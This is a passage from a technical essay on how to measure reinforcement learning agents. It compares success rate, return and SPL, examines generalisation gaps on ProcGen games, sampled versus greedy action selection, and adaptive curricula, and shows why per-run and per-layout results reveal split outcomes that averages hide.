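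The two criteria agree in a maze, where the episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal. Habitat avoids the problem by making the agent declare that it has arrived.

### How close is close enough

Tian and colleagues also trained a robot arm to push a box across a table to a target position and angle. A trial succeeded if the box finished within 5 centimetres of the target position and within 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) of the target angle. Their agent succeeded 96.8% of the time when it received a detailed reward at every step. This criterion counts a box 4.9 centimetres away and 28 degrees off as a success, but a box 5.1 centimetres away at exactly the right angle as a failure.

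The reward still varies with distance once a box is inside the tolerance. It subtracts 350 points per step for each metre of distance, so the agent loses 14 points a step when a box is 4 centimetres off and 3.5 when it is 1 centimetre off. An agent that became more precise would get a higher return with no change in its success rate. Whether the extra precision matters depends on what the box is for. Reporting the success rate at several distances, such as 1, 2 and 5 centimetres, would let readers decide.

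### How long the agent gets

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance*, measured how the time limit affects a fixed policy's success rate. They tested the hand-written scripts that Meta-World provides for each task over 100 episodes, with limits of 150 and 200 steps. Under the longer limit, the success rate on Disassemble rose from 50% to 91%, and the number of tasks with a success rate above 90% rose from 42 to all 50.

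A learning agent that scores 50% on Disassemble matches the script under the shorter step limit but falls far behind it under the longer one. Tian and colleagues gave their Meta-World agents 500 steps. Because limits vary this much, a success rate means little without its step limit. A longer limit can raise but not lower a fixed policy's any-time success, but it can lower final-step success by giving the arm more time to knock the object away. It can also help an agent that wanders until it finds the goal by chance.

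So success rate does take account of speed, but only at one cut-off. In MiniGrid, average return takes account of speed at every cut-off. Let F(t) be the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal within t steps, and let T be the time limit. Then

average return = 0.1 × F(T) + 0.9 × [F(0) + F(1) + … + F(T − 1)] ÷ T

To see why, take an episode that succeeds at step τ. It counts towards F(T) and towards F(t) for each of the T − τ values of t from τ to T − 1. It therefore contributes 0.1 + 0.9 × (T − τ) ÷ T, which equals 1 − 0.9 × τ ÷ T, the MiniGrid reward.

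Average return in MiniGrid is therefore a weighted average of success rates. The success rate at the full limit has a weight of one tenth, and the success rates at all shorter limits together have the other nine tenths. If return rises while the success rate at the full limit stays flat, the agent must be solving more mazes within some shorter limit. A graph of F(t) would show at which limits the success rate rose, without requiring extra episodes.

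### When every agent scores zero

The usual objection to success rates is that they are too coarse for hard tasks. If every method scores 0%, the success rate cannot show which one came closest. An agent that finds the key, opens the door and runs out of time just short of the goal gets the same score as one that spins on the spot.

Return can also fail to show progress. In *Curriculum-based Asymmetric Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2022) needed a measure of progress during training to decide when to share learning between tasks. They observe that normalised return may hardly change on difficult tasks with sparse rewards, so they used the policy loss, which the training algorithm computes for its own updates. This loss may help steer training, but it doesn't measure how much of the task an agent can do.

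On six of the 18 environments in Schraner's MiniGrid thesis, the best agent from every training method had an average return of 0.00. When the only reward comes from completing the task, return is zero whenever success is zero, so it can't distinguish between agents that always fail. It can do so only if the reward includes partial credit, and then return can rise without any new successes.

A separate graded measure can add the missing detail without changing the criterion for success. Joshi and colleagues used one for a four-legged robot crossing obstacle courses. Each course has a series of waypoints, and the robot's progress is the share it has passed when the episode ends. Only a robot that crosses the whole course gets 100%. On their harder set of courses, a plain PPO agent averaged 55% progress, which rose to 68% when training started on easy courses and moved to harder ones as the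 robot improved.

The caption on these results mislabels average progress as a success rate. An average of 50% could mean that the robot finishes half its courses and falls at the start of the others, or that it stops halfway through every course. Reporting the share of episodes that reach each waypoint would distinguish these cases, and the share that reach the last waypoint is the success rate.

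Milestones work best when every successful attempt must reach them. In a DoorKey maze where a locked door is the only way through, picking up the key and opening the door are safe choices. A waypoint that an agent could bypass is riskier, because a good solution would lose credit for differing from the designer's.

### Success weighted by path length

Navigation researchers often want to credit efficient routes without giving anything for failure. Success weighted by path length (SPL) does this by multiplying each success by the ratio of the shortest path to the path taken:

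SPL = (1 ÷ N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ ÷ max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of episodes. For episode i, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal, and pᵢ is the length of the agent's path. The maximum in the denominator keeps any episode from scoring above 1, since an agent that stops slightly short of the goal, within the permitted distance, can take a path shorter than ℓᵢ.

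Here are three invented episodes:

| Episode | Success | Shortest path | Path taken | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 8 m | 10 m | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| 2 | Yes | 5 m | 20 m | 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 |
| 3 | No | 12 m | 15 m | 0 |

The SPL is (0.80 + 0.25 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.35, and the success rate is 67%. An agent that succeeded in 35% of its episodes, always by the shortest path, would also have an SPL of 0.35, so SPL should be reported with the success rate. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives the average efficiency of the successful episodes, which is about 0.53 here.

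Unlike MiniGrid's reward, SPL does not penalise an agent because a layout's shortest route is long. In a maze whose shortest route takes 80 of the 100 allowed steps, an agent that takes this route earns a return of 0.28 but an SPL of 1. An SPL of 1 may be unattainable in a building that the agent has never seen, because even an excellent navigator without a map will sometimes walk into a dead end. SPL also gives no credit for a near miss, so it cannot distinguish between agents that always fail.

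### Tasks without a finish line

Some tasks have no point at which the agent is done. In *Learning Exploration Policies for Navigation*, Chen, Gupta and Gupta (2019) trained an agent to explore 20 houses and tested it in 20 others. At each step, the agent earned a reward for any new area it added to its map, minus a penalty for collisions. Each episode lasted 500 steps.

A researcher could define success as mapping 80% of a house, but that threshold would be arbitrary, and an agent that improved from 50% to 75% would show no improvement in success rate. The sum of the mapping rewards, without discounting or weighting, is more informative. Each reward is the increase in mapped area, so the sum equals the total area mapped during the episode, which is what the designer cares about. The full return is a slightly worse measure because it also counts collisions. Chen and colleagues used the area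 covered to judge exploration. They also tested whether the exploration helped with later navigation tasks, where success is easier to define.

Packer et al. set a finish line at 20 metres for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, but He et al. considered success hard to define for this robot and scored it by return. Their agents averaged between about 7,000 and 11,000 points over episodes of 1,000 steps. A 20-metre criterion would probably have passed nearly all of them and hidden the differences the researchers wanted to study. Reporting the share of episodes in which the robot passes each of several milestones, such as 20, 100 and 300 metres, would retain more of those differences without depending on the reward function.

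Using return here brings back the problem that Packer and colleagues wanted to avoid. One of the HalfCheetah benchmarks averages return over five strengths of gravity, from half to one and a half times normal. If the highest possible return differs between these strengths, the average will give more weight to some of them, as it did to the layout full of coins. Dividing each return by the score of an agent trained only at that strength would reduce the imbalance.

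## When gains on training layouts do not reach new ones

A high return or success rate is of limited use if the agent achieves it only on the layouts it trained on. To check for this, an evaluator compares the same measure on training and held-out layouts, using the two numbers in one row of the table of four. Any difference comes from the agent's unfamiliarity with the held-out layouts, from one set being harder than the other, or from chance.

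### How an agent memorises layouts

Suppose an agent trains on N layouts, c₁ to c_N, and write J(π, c) for the average return of policy π on layout c. Training raises the average

Ĵ(π) = [J(π, c₁) + … + J(π, c_N)] ÷ N

but the designer cares about R(π), the average over everything the generator can produce. If someone fixes a policy before drawing the layouts, Ĵ(π) will be too high for some draws and too low for others, and on average it will equal R(π). A trained policy is different because training used those same N layouts to choose it. Policies that happen to suit them have an advantage, so Ĵ of the trained policy tends to be higher than its R. This is overfitting. It usually shrinks as N grows, because it is harder to suit thousands of layouts by accident than to suit ten.

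Memorisation is an extreme case. In a platform game, an agent could learn to jump whenever there is a pit ahead. It could also learn to jump whenever a certain cloud appears above a certain crate, because in one training level that view comes just before a pit. Both rules produce the same jump and the same reward in that level, so the reward does not favour the rule about pits, even though only that rule works in a new level.

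### How many layouts are enough

In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues measured how overfitting depends on the number of training layouts. They trained agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps with either a small three-layer network or a deeper one. The scores below are out of 100. The coin is the only reward, so the scores are best read as percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, held-out | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, held-out |
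|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 30.5 | 99.4 | 30.4 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 36.6 | 99.2 | 54.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 50.6 | 97.7 | 87.2 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 70.3 | 98.0 | 94.4 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 95.5 |

The deeper network's training score stayed between about 98 and 99 while its held-out score tripled, so these agents would have looked equally good on training scores alone.

The agents in the bottom row, trained on unlimited levels, met about two million of them and had little chance to memorise any. They still scored lower on the test levels than in training, by 2.6 points with the deeper network and 13.7 with the small one. Much of the small network's 19-point gap with 16,000 levels may therefore come from something other than memorisation. The deeper network's 44-point gap with 500 levels is far too large to attribute mainly to other causes.

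Agents needed many more training layouts to generalise to new mazes. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only a 9 × 9 patch around itself and has 500 steps to find the goal in a maze up to 25 cells wide. Agents trained on 1,000 mazes solved 92% of those mazes but only 37% of the test mazes. Test success rose to 67% with 16,000 training mazes and 97% with 256,000, while training success was never below 92%.

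A harder game, CoinRun-Platforms, gives 1 point for each coin and 9 more for collecting them all. Agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels but only 2.2 on new ones, while agents trained on 102,400 levels averaged 13.8 on both. As Cobbe and colleagues added training levels, training return first fell, reaching 10.4 with 1,600 levels, then rose to 16.0 with an unlimited supply. They suggest that a large set includes enough easy levels to teach skills that help on the hard ones.

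Standard methods from other areas of machine learning, such as penalising large weights or randomly altering the images, narrowed the gap between training and new levels when agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels. Making the agents act more randomly during training helped more. The networks were small by current standards, so the number of training levels each game needed may not apply to newer agents.

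### Training return as a guide to robustness

Researchers also use training return to choose between algorithms. Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this method selects algorithms that cope well with change. They trained seven variants of PPO on five simulated control tasks, including HalfCheetah and the walking robot Walker2d. They then tested the agents with noise added to their observations, their actions or the physics at each step, or with properties such as body mass and friction changed for a whole episode.

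For each task and disturbance, Zhao and colleagues correlated training return with return under disturbance across the seven variants. Of the 20 correlations, 18 were negative. The strongest was −0.95, for HalfCheetah with noisy observations.

Three things weaken this evidence. With only seven variants, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and only three of the 20 correlations are that strong. The correlations for each task are also not independent, because they reuse the same seven training returns. Finally, none of the disturbances changed a layout, so the study applies only indirectly to mazes and game levels.

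Another of their experiments shows one way a negative relationship can arise. Walker2d agents trained without noise averaged a training return of 3,129, compared with 2,695 for agents trained with noisy actions. When Zhao and colleagues tested both groups with noisy actions, the agents trained without noise averaged 2,096 and those trained with it averaged 3,044. The agents with the lower training return had practised under harder conditions, which prepared them better for the test.

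### Heist

A more recent study, *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026), compares agents with chance on both training and held-out layouts. Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 layouts from each of eight ProcGen games and tested them on 100 held-out layouts from the same generator. Each game had six runs of 8 million steps, with three training seeds for each of two network designs. Three games also had runs of 25 million steps. Keshari tested the final checkpoint of each run for 384 episodes on each set of layouts, and measured chance performance on the same layouts with the same code.

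In Heist, the player collects keys and opens locks to reach a gem. The only reward is 10 for reaching the gem, so average return is ten times the success rate.

| | Training layouts | Held-out layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Random floor | 3.54 (35%) | 3.15 (32%) |
| Agents after 8 million steps | 4.42 (44%) | 2.88 (29%) |
| Agents after 25 million steps | 6.94 (69%) | 3.00 (30%) |

After 25 million steps, the agents solved the training layouts about twice as often as random play did. On new layouts, they did not do detectably better than random play. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 7 percentage points worse than random to 4 points better, so a small benefit is possible.

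The agents in the bottom two rows differ in more than training length. The 8-million-step runs collected experience from 16 copies of the game at once, and the 25-million-step runs from 256. The longer runs therefore updated the policy only about 381 times, on much larger batches, compared with 1,953 times in the shorter runs. This difference, as well as the extra steps, may have contributed to the rise from 44% to 69%. It does not affect the contrast between 69% and 30%, because both figures come from the same checkpoints.

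Memorisation is the obvious explanation, since agents that had learned in general to find keys and open locks should have beaten random play on new layouts. Keshari always used 200 training layouts, so the study doesn't show how many would have been enough. Other agents probably fail to generalise on Heist too, because the held-out curve for the game in the original ProcGen paper also ends at about 2, near the return from random play.

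Research on language models offers an analogy, although physics problems differ from layouts. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, used reinforcement learning to train an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems. Training repeatedly on 60 hard problems raised the solve rate on them from 10% to 28% but did not improve results on 293 other hard problems or on a held-out set. Ordinary training did raise the held-out score, from 0.16 to 0.26, because the model finished more answers within the length limit, but its finished answers were no more likely to be right. These experiments were small, with at most 60 updates, and longer training might transfer better.

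### Reading a generalisation gap

The generalisation gap grew in all three games that Keshari trained for longer, but held-out return did something different in each:

| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M → 25M steps | Gap, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 | 1.67 |
| Fruitbot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 | −2.66 |
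| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 | 3.15 |

In Starpilot, a shooting game, held-out return rose by half, and the gap widened only because training return rose slightly more. Choosing agents by the smallest gap would favour those trained for 8 million steps, which are much worse on new layouts. In Fruitbot, where the player steers towards fruit and away from other food, the agents with higher training return did worse on new layouts. This is what people usually mean by overfitting, but those agents still scored far above the random floor.

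The gap therefore needs to be read alongside the held-out score and the random floor. Let T and H be the training and held-out returns, and f_T and f_H the random floors on the same layouts. The share of the agent's advantage over random play that carries over to new layouts is

(H − f_H) ÷ (T − f_T)

For the agents trained for 25 million steps, this ratio is 92% in Starpilot, 81% in Fruitbot and −4% in Heist. The ratio is only useful when the agent clearly beats random play on its training layouts. After 8 million steps, the Heist agents scored only 0.88 above random play on their training layouts. That difference was not statistically significant, so dividing by it would mostly magnify noise.

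The gap has a similar weakness when scores are near chance. After 25 million steps, Keshari's standard network had a gap of 4.47 in Heist and the alternative design had one of 3.41. The difference was statistically significant, and it would be natural to conclude that the alternative generalises better. But its held-out return was 3.34 and the standard network's was 2.67, and neither could be distinguished from the random floor of 3.15. The experiment gives little reason to think that either design learned anything useful for new Heist layouts. (A different draw of held-out layouts can also shift a comparison this close.)

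Scores on training and held-out layouts can differ even for an untrained policy. In Heist, a random policy scored 0.39 higher on the training layouts than on the held-out ones. It can't have memorised any layouts, so the difference must come from chance or from the training layouts being slightly easier.

Beating random play on new layouts is weak evidence of generalisation, because a policy can do it by learning which buttons tend to bring reward, without responding to the layout at all. The original ProcGen paper reports scores for policies trained without seeing the game. In Dodgeball, this blind policy scored 1.5. Keshari's 8-million-step agents averaged 1.09 on new layouts, which is more than twice the random score of 0.47 but lower than the blind policy's score.

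The agents in this study were also fairly weak. The 8-million-step agents averaged 0.19 on held-out layouts, on a scale where the blind policy scores 0 and the maximum is 1. Unlike standard ProcGen code, Keshari's code did not rescale or clip the rewards during training, which may have held the agents back.

### Sampling an action or taking the most probable one

An evaluator can choose each action either by sampling from the policy's probabilities, so that an action with a probability of 30% is chosen 30% of the time, or greedily, by always taking the most probable action. All the ProcGen scores above come from sampling.

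In Miner, where the player digs through earth for diamonds, the choice changes the result completely. Keshari tested the same six checkpoints on the same held-out layouts both ways:

| | Held-out return in Miner |
|---|---|
| Sampled actions | 5.93 |
| Greedy actions | 0.60 |
| Random floor | 1.17 |

With sampling, all six runs beat random play. With greedy actions, all six did worse than random play.

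One possible reason is that a greedy agent can get stuck. Suppose an agent without memory reaches a dead end in a maze where nothing else moves, and gives "left" a probability of 40% and "right" 35%. If a wall is on the left, the greedy agent keeps walking into it until time runs out, because its view never changes. An agent that samples its actions will soon go right. Keshari considers this kind of repetition plausible but did not isolate it.

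Keshari tested another explanation, that the policy splits probability among equivalent actions. ProcGen has 15 actions, and in Miner three of them move the player left. If a policy gives each of those three a probability of 20% and "up" 25%, sampling moves the player left 60% of the time, but the greedy rule always goes up. To correct for this, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the most probable move. This changed the type of move on 38% of steps in Miner, but the return was 0.47, no better than before. Split probabilities are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although Keshari identified equivalent actions from random play, and some may not be equivalent in the situations that a trained agent reaches.

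Greedy actions are sometimes worse, but in Fruitbot they raised held-out return from 22.89 to 25.79, so no fixed correction can convert between scores obtained with and without them.

The choice between sampled and greedy actions also changes the generalisation gap. Miner's gap was 1.55 with sampling and 0.61 with greedy actions. The greedy agents' training return was only 1.21, about the same as random play, so they had almost no advantage to lose on new layouts, and their smaller gap does not show that they generalised better.

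Sampling tests the policy as PPO trained it, while greedy actions make sense if the agent will act that way in use. Evaluators should use the same rule on both sets of layouts and state it with the results. Keshari examined the public code for 12 ProcGen projects, 11 of which evaluated agents on held-out layouts. All 11 sampled actions for PPO-type agents, but nine did so without any explicit choice at the point of evaluation.

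A policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions, is an unreliable substitute for the random floor when judging whether an agent is still close to random. Miner's policies had 77% of the maximum possible entropy and still scored five times the floor, partly because much of their apparent randomness was between actions with the same effect. Measuring the floor directly takes only minutes.

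### Scores logged during training

Six of the 11 projects took their held-out scores from a running average of recent episodes, which the software logged during training. Suppose such an average covers 100 episodes, and halfway through them an update damages the policy, cutting its success rate from 80% to 20%. The log then shows about 50%, although the latest checkpoint succeeds only 20% of the time.

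The six projects calculated their training scores in the same way, so the comparison was fair. But because the scores are averages over a stretch of training, the resulting gap can't be attributed to a particular agent. Keshari did not measure how much these averages differ from a fixed checkpoint's scores. The difference is probably small when the policy is changing slowly.

### When the training layouts keep changing

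The agents discussed so far trained on layouts from a fixed set or distribution. An adaptive curriculum changes the mix of layouts during training, usually to focus on those the agent can learn most from. Training return then depends on the curriculum as well as on the agent's ability.

For example, suppose half the training layouts are easy and half are hard, and an agent solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Its training success rate is 60%. Later it solves 95% of the easy layouts and 45% of the hard ones, but the curriculum has moved to 10% easy and 90% hard, so its training success rate is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 45% = 50%. The rate has fallen by 10 percentage points even though the agent has improved on both kinds of layout. Splitting the change as before gives +12 points for the agent's improvement and −22 for the harder mix. Similarly, a curriculum that moved towards easier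 layouts could raise the training success rate of an agent that had learned nothing.

Some curricula choose layouts in a way that makes the training success rate almost uninformative. SFL, for example, favours layouts with a high value of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on the layout. This value is highest when p is 50%. As the agent masters a layout, the curriculum replaces it with a harder one, so the training success rate can stay at about the same level however much the agent improves.

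Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (*Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, 2026) studied several such methods on Kinetix physics puzzles. They looked most closely at prioritised level replay (PLR), which stores levels and returns to those where it estimates the agent still has most to gain. They compared ordinary PPO agents with "stabilised" ones, which limited the size of some network weights and learned to predict future reward in a different way.

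PLR used the same rule for both groups, but its priorities depend on the agent's own results, so the groups trained on different levels. Comparing their training returns would therefore have been unfair. On the most complex puzzles, PLR also kept prioritising levels that the ordinary agents seldom solved and seemed unlikely to learn from soon, which would lower their training return.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues avoided this problem by evaluating agents on levels that the curriculum did not choose. They measured return on newly generated random levels and solve rate on the hand-designed held-out levels. When they extended PLR training on the simplest puzzles from 2 billion to 5 billion steps, the ordinary agents' return declined. The stabilised agents' return kept rising, while their solve rate held steady.

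Return and success diverged here, but the two curves differ in the levels they cover as well as in what they measure. Memorisation is an unlikely cause, because the generator can produce so many puzzles that a random one is almost certainly new to the agent. The stabilised agents may have solved more random puzzles without getting better at hand-designed ones, in which case their new skill was specific to the kind of puzzle the generator makes. Or they may have solved no more puzzles of either kind, but earned more return by touching red less often or bringing the green and blue shapes closer together.

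Obando-Ceron and colleagues treat return as a measure of partial progress and solve rate as a measure of completion, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first. A solve rate for the random levels would help decide between them. If it rose with return, the agents were completing more of the generator's puzzles, and we would still need to explain why that skill did not carry over to puzzles that people designed.

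## What separate curves for each run and layout reveal

Most published curves of return or success average several training runs. An average success rate of 40% could come from five agents that each solve 40% of the held-out mazes, or from two agents that solve them all and three that solve none. The average alone does not show whether the training method reliably produces mediocre agents or occasionally excellent ones.

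### Five runs that average 40%

Here are three invented sets of five runs with the same mean:

| | Success rates (%) | Mean | Standard error | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alike | 40, 40, 40, 40, 40 | 40% | 0 | 40% |
| Spread out | 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 | 40% | 10.6 points | 40% |
| Split | 0, 0, 0, 100, 100 | 40% | 24.5 points | 33% |

The standard error is the standard deviation of the runs divided by the square root of their number. Many graphs show it as a shaded band around the mean. The interquartile mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the runs and averages the rest. With five runs, it leaves out the lowest and the highest.

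For the split runs, the band runs from 15.5% to 64.5%, and none of the five agents falls inside it. The usual 95% confidence interval is even worse, at −28% to 108%, because its formula assumes scores cluster around the mean in a bell shape.

The width of the band is still a useful clue. Success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so for n runs with mean m the standard error can't exceed

√(m(1 − m) ÷ (n − 1))

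For a given mean and number of runs, the standard error reaches its maximum only if the runs split completely, with each scoring 0% or 100%. For five runs averaging 40%, that maximum is 24.5 points, so a reader who knows the mean, the standard error and the number of runs can recognise a complete split. A partial split is harder to distinguish from runs that are spread out.

The interquartile mean can hide failures. If 16 of 20 runs solve every maze and four solve none, the mean is 80% but the interquartile mean is 100%, because it leaves out the lowest quarter of runs, which includes all four failures.

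Five separate curves make the split easy to see and also show how it developed, which a list of final scores can't. Two runs may have learned the task while the other three never did. It's also possible that every run keeps switching between solving all the mazes and solving none, and that two happened to be solving them at the final evaluation. In that case, saving each run's best checkpoint, chosen on a separate set of layouts, could produce a successful agent from all five runs.

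### A rising average with three stalled runs

A mean return curve can climb smoothly even if most runs learn nothing. In this invented example with the MiniGrid reward, a run that takes off (starts to learn the task) solves every maze from then on and gradually gets faster:

| Training steps | Return, run 1 | Return, run 2 | Return, runs 3–5 | Mean return | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
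| 1 million | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 million | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 3 million | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 40% |
| 4 million | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.32 | 40% |
| 5 million | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 40% |

From 3 million steps onwards, mean return rises by half because some agents find shorter routes through the mazes, while mean success stays at 40%. No single agent solves 40% of mazes, though, and three have made no progress in 5 million steps. Someone who saw only the averages would miss both facts and might expect more training to help all the agents.

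### Runs by layouts

The same ambiguity arises across layouts. Suppose four runs each attempt four layouts, A to D, and the overall success rate is 50%. The table lists the layouts that each run solves:

| | Same half | Half the runs | Own half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A, B | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| Run 2 | A, B | A, B, C, D | B, C |
| Run 3 | A, B | none | C, D |
| Run 4 | A, B | none | D, A |

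If every run solves only layouts A and B, the training method works consistently, and the researcher should look at what makes C and D hard. If half the runs solve all four layouts, the agents can learn every layout and the problem is unreliable training. If different runs solve different pairs, and every layout is solved by some run, each layout can be learned, but no single agent has learned them all.

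Success rates for each run reveal the "half the runs" pattern, and success rates for each layout reveal the "same half" pattern. In the "own half" pattern, every run solves 50% of layouts and 50% of runs solve each layout, so identifying it requires the results for each run on each layout.

### Split outcomes on Sokoban levels

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) published success rates for each test layout in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. Their method, DEGen, trains a second network to design levels that challenge the agent. This network builds each level piece by piece as the agent explores it. One test used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto storage squares. They trained eight runs per method on 9 × 9 levels and tested them on 20 hand-made levels.

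DEGen solved 49% of attempts on average, but its rate was 100% on three levels and 0% on four. No other method solved those four levels either. The table compares a few levels with the best version of ACCEL, a method that makes new training levels by editing earlier ones:

| Sokoban level | DEGen | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.45 ± 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.50 ± 0.15 | 0.50 ± 0.13 |
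| 12 | 0.30 ± 0.15 | 0.29 ± 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.51 ± 0.02 |

The figures after the ± are standard errors over the eight runs. On level 5, DEGen's standard error of 0.16 is the largest possible for eight runs with a mean of 0.24, so about two runs must have solved the level nearly every time, while the other six hardly ever did.

On level 12, the two methods have almost the same success rate but very different standard errors. The published rates look like multiples of 1/80, which would be consistent with each of the eight runs attempting each level ten times. With that many attempts, eight identical agents with a 29% chance of success would have a standard error of about 0.05, close to ACCEL's 0.06. DEGen's standard error of 0.15 could come from three runs that solve the level 80% of the time and five that never solve it.

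Level 8 is less clear. A standard error of 0.15 fits four runs at 90% and four at 10%, but it also fits eight runs spread from 0% to 100%, and only the separate scores would distinguish these cases.

The standard error of DEGen's overall average suggests that its runs were about equally good overall, with different runs solving different levels. The published figure is about 0.02, which is what we would expect if success on one level were unrelated to success on the others. If the same runs had done well on every level, it would be about 0.06, the average of the standard errors for the 20 levels.

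Averages over layouts can hide differences between methods too. Two versions of prioritised level replay both had an average success rate of 36%, but one solved level 4 in 16% of attempts and level 7 in 60%, while the other solved them in 44% and 35%.

### Runs that learn everything or nothing

Much starker splits occurred in a study by Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch to play text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a locked chest blocks the exit and the player has a key and a hammer. The key normally works 80% of the time. In 5% of puzzles the lock has changed, so the key never works and only the hammer does. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

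0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2²) = 57%

and the hammer is the better choice. The study tested nine rules of this kind, each with its own obstacle and usual tool.

The models first learned by imitating recorded games. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues controlled how often those games showed a timely switch of tools, from one in every 23 decisions made after two failures to one in every 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, in which a model attempts the same puzzle several times and learns from the difference between each attempt's reward and the group's average. The model learns nothing from a group in which all the attempts fail or all succeed.

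Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch on none of the nine rules, 53 learned to switch on all nine, and 19 fell in between. A run counted as having learned a rule if its probability of switching rose by more than 5 percentage points, which is a low threshold. The average was between two and three rules per run, but very few runs were close to it. Runs that learned to switch seem to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool, because they tried it even on rules where they had almost never done so in training.

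A count made before training predicted which runs would take off. Let qᵢ be the probability that one attempt at puzzle i switches at the right time and wins, and let N be the number of attempts in a group. The expected number of successful groups is

the sum, over all groups, of 1 − (1 − qᵢ)^N

Across 400 runs, a run's chance of taking off rose with its expected number of successful groups, from one in ten at about 10 groups to one in two at about 35 and nine in ten at about 80.

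The count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. Suppose a run makes 102,400 attempts, the lock has changed in 5% of puzzles, and each attempt at those puzzles has a 1% chance of a winning switch. The run can expect about 51 winning switches however it groups its attempts, but these are spread across about 50 groups when the group size is 4 and only about 18 when it is 256. In the experiment, nine out of ten runs improved sharply with groups of 4, but only one in ten did with groups of 256.

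A stalled run may therefore need more training instead of a fresh start. When the timely switch appeared in only one in 232 decisions, no run took off on the standard budget, but 15 of 20 did with four to eight times as much training. With a fixed budget, nine of ten seeds took off in one uninterrupted run, but only three did when the budget was divided among eight restarts.

The models were small, with up to 85 million parameters, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues didn't test PPO. The threshold of 35 also moved when they changed the training recipe, so we can't assume it holds for mazes. But a maze agent that is rewarded only at the goal has the same underlying problem, because it can't learn from a success it never has.

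### What the standard advice shows

Averaging only a few runs can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson and colleagues ran the same algorithm ten times, changing only the seed. They averaged the runs in two groups of five, and the resulting curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer, and that some papers average only their best runs. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) found a similar discrepancy on HalfCheetah and noted that several public codebases include a search for the best seed.

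Split outcomes make such discrepancies likely. If four of ten runs solve everything and six solve nothing, randomly dividing them into two groups of five gives average success rates at least 40 percentage points apart 52% of the time. Adding runs makes the average more reliable, but a typical agent's success rate still won't be close to it.

In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) recommend showing how much returns vary between runs. They trained 1,000 agents with the DQN algorithm on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The mean return was about −425, but most agents scored about −450 and a smaller group scored about −250.

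They also warn that a small sample may miss rare failures. On another task, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN runs did very badly. The chance that ten runs include none of these failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the method then looks better and more consistent than it is.

One of their suggestions is a tolerance interval, a range that contains the scores of, say, at least 90% of all the agents the algorithm would produce, with 95% confidence. As runs accumulate, a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, but a tolerance interval approaches the true spread between agents. For split runs, it would stretch from 0% to 100%, showing that agents differ greatly but not that none lies in the middle. Without assumptions about how scores are distributed, it also requires 46 runs, with the lowest and highest scores as its ends. With five runs, the range between the lowest and highest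 scores has only an 8% chance of containing at least 90% of agents' scores.

Plotting every run shows the range of results and the gap between high and low ones, and it requires no extra experiments. But five runs are too few to estimate precisely how common each outcome is. If performance rises sharply in two of five runs, the 95% interval for the true share of such runs is 5% to 85%.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, addressed the different problem of comparing algorithms over many games with only three to ten runs per game. They recommend the interquartile mean because a few extreme scores can't dominate it and it varies less between repeats than the median. They apply it to the scores from all games and runs together. Patterson and colleagues agree that this makes sense across games, since some are trivial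 and others nearly impossible, but object to using it to discard failed runs. Some of their DQN agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode, and anyone considering the algorithm would want to know that.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend performance profiles, which plot the share of scores above each threshold τ:

F(τ) = number of scores above τ ÷ total number of scores

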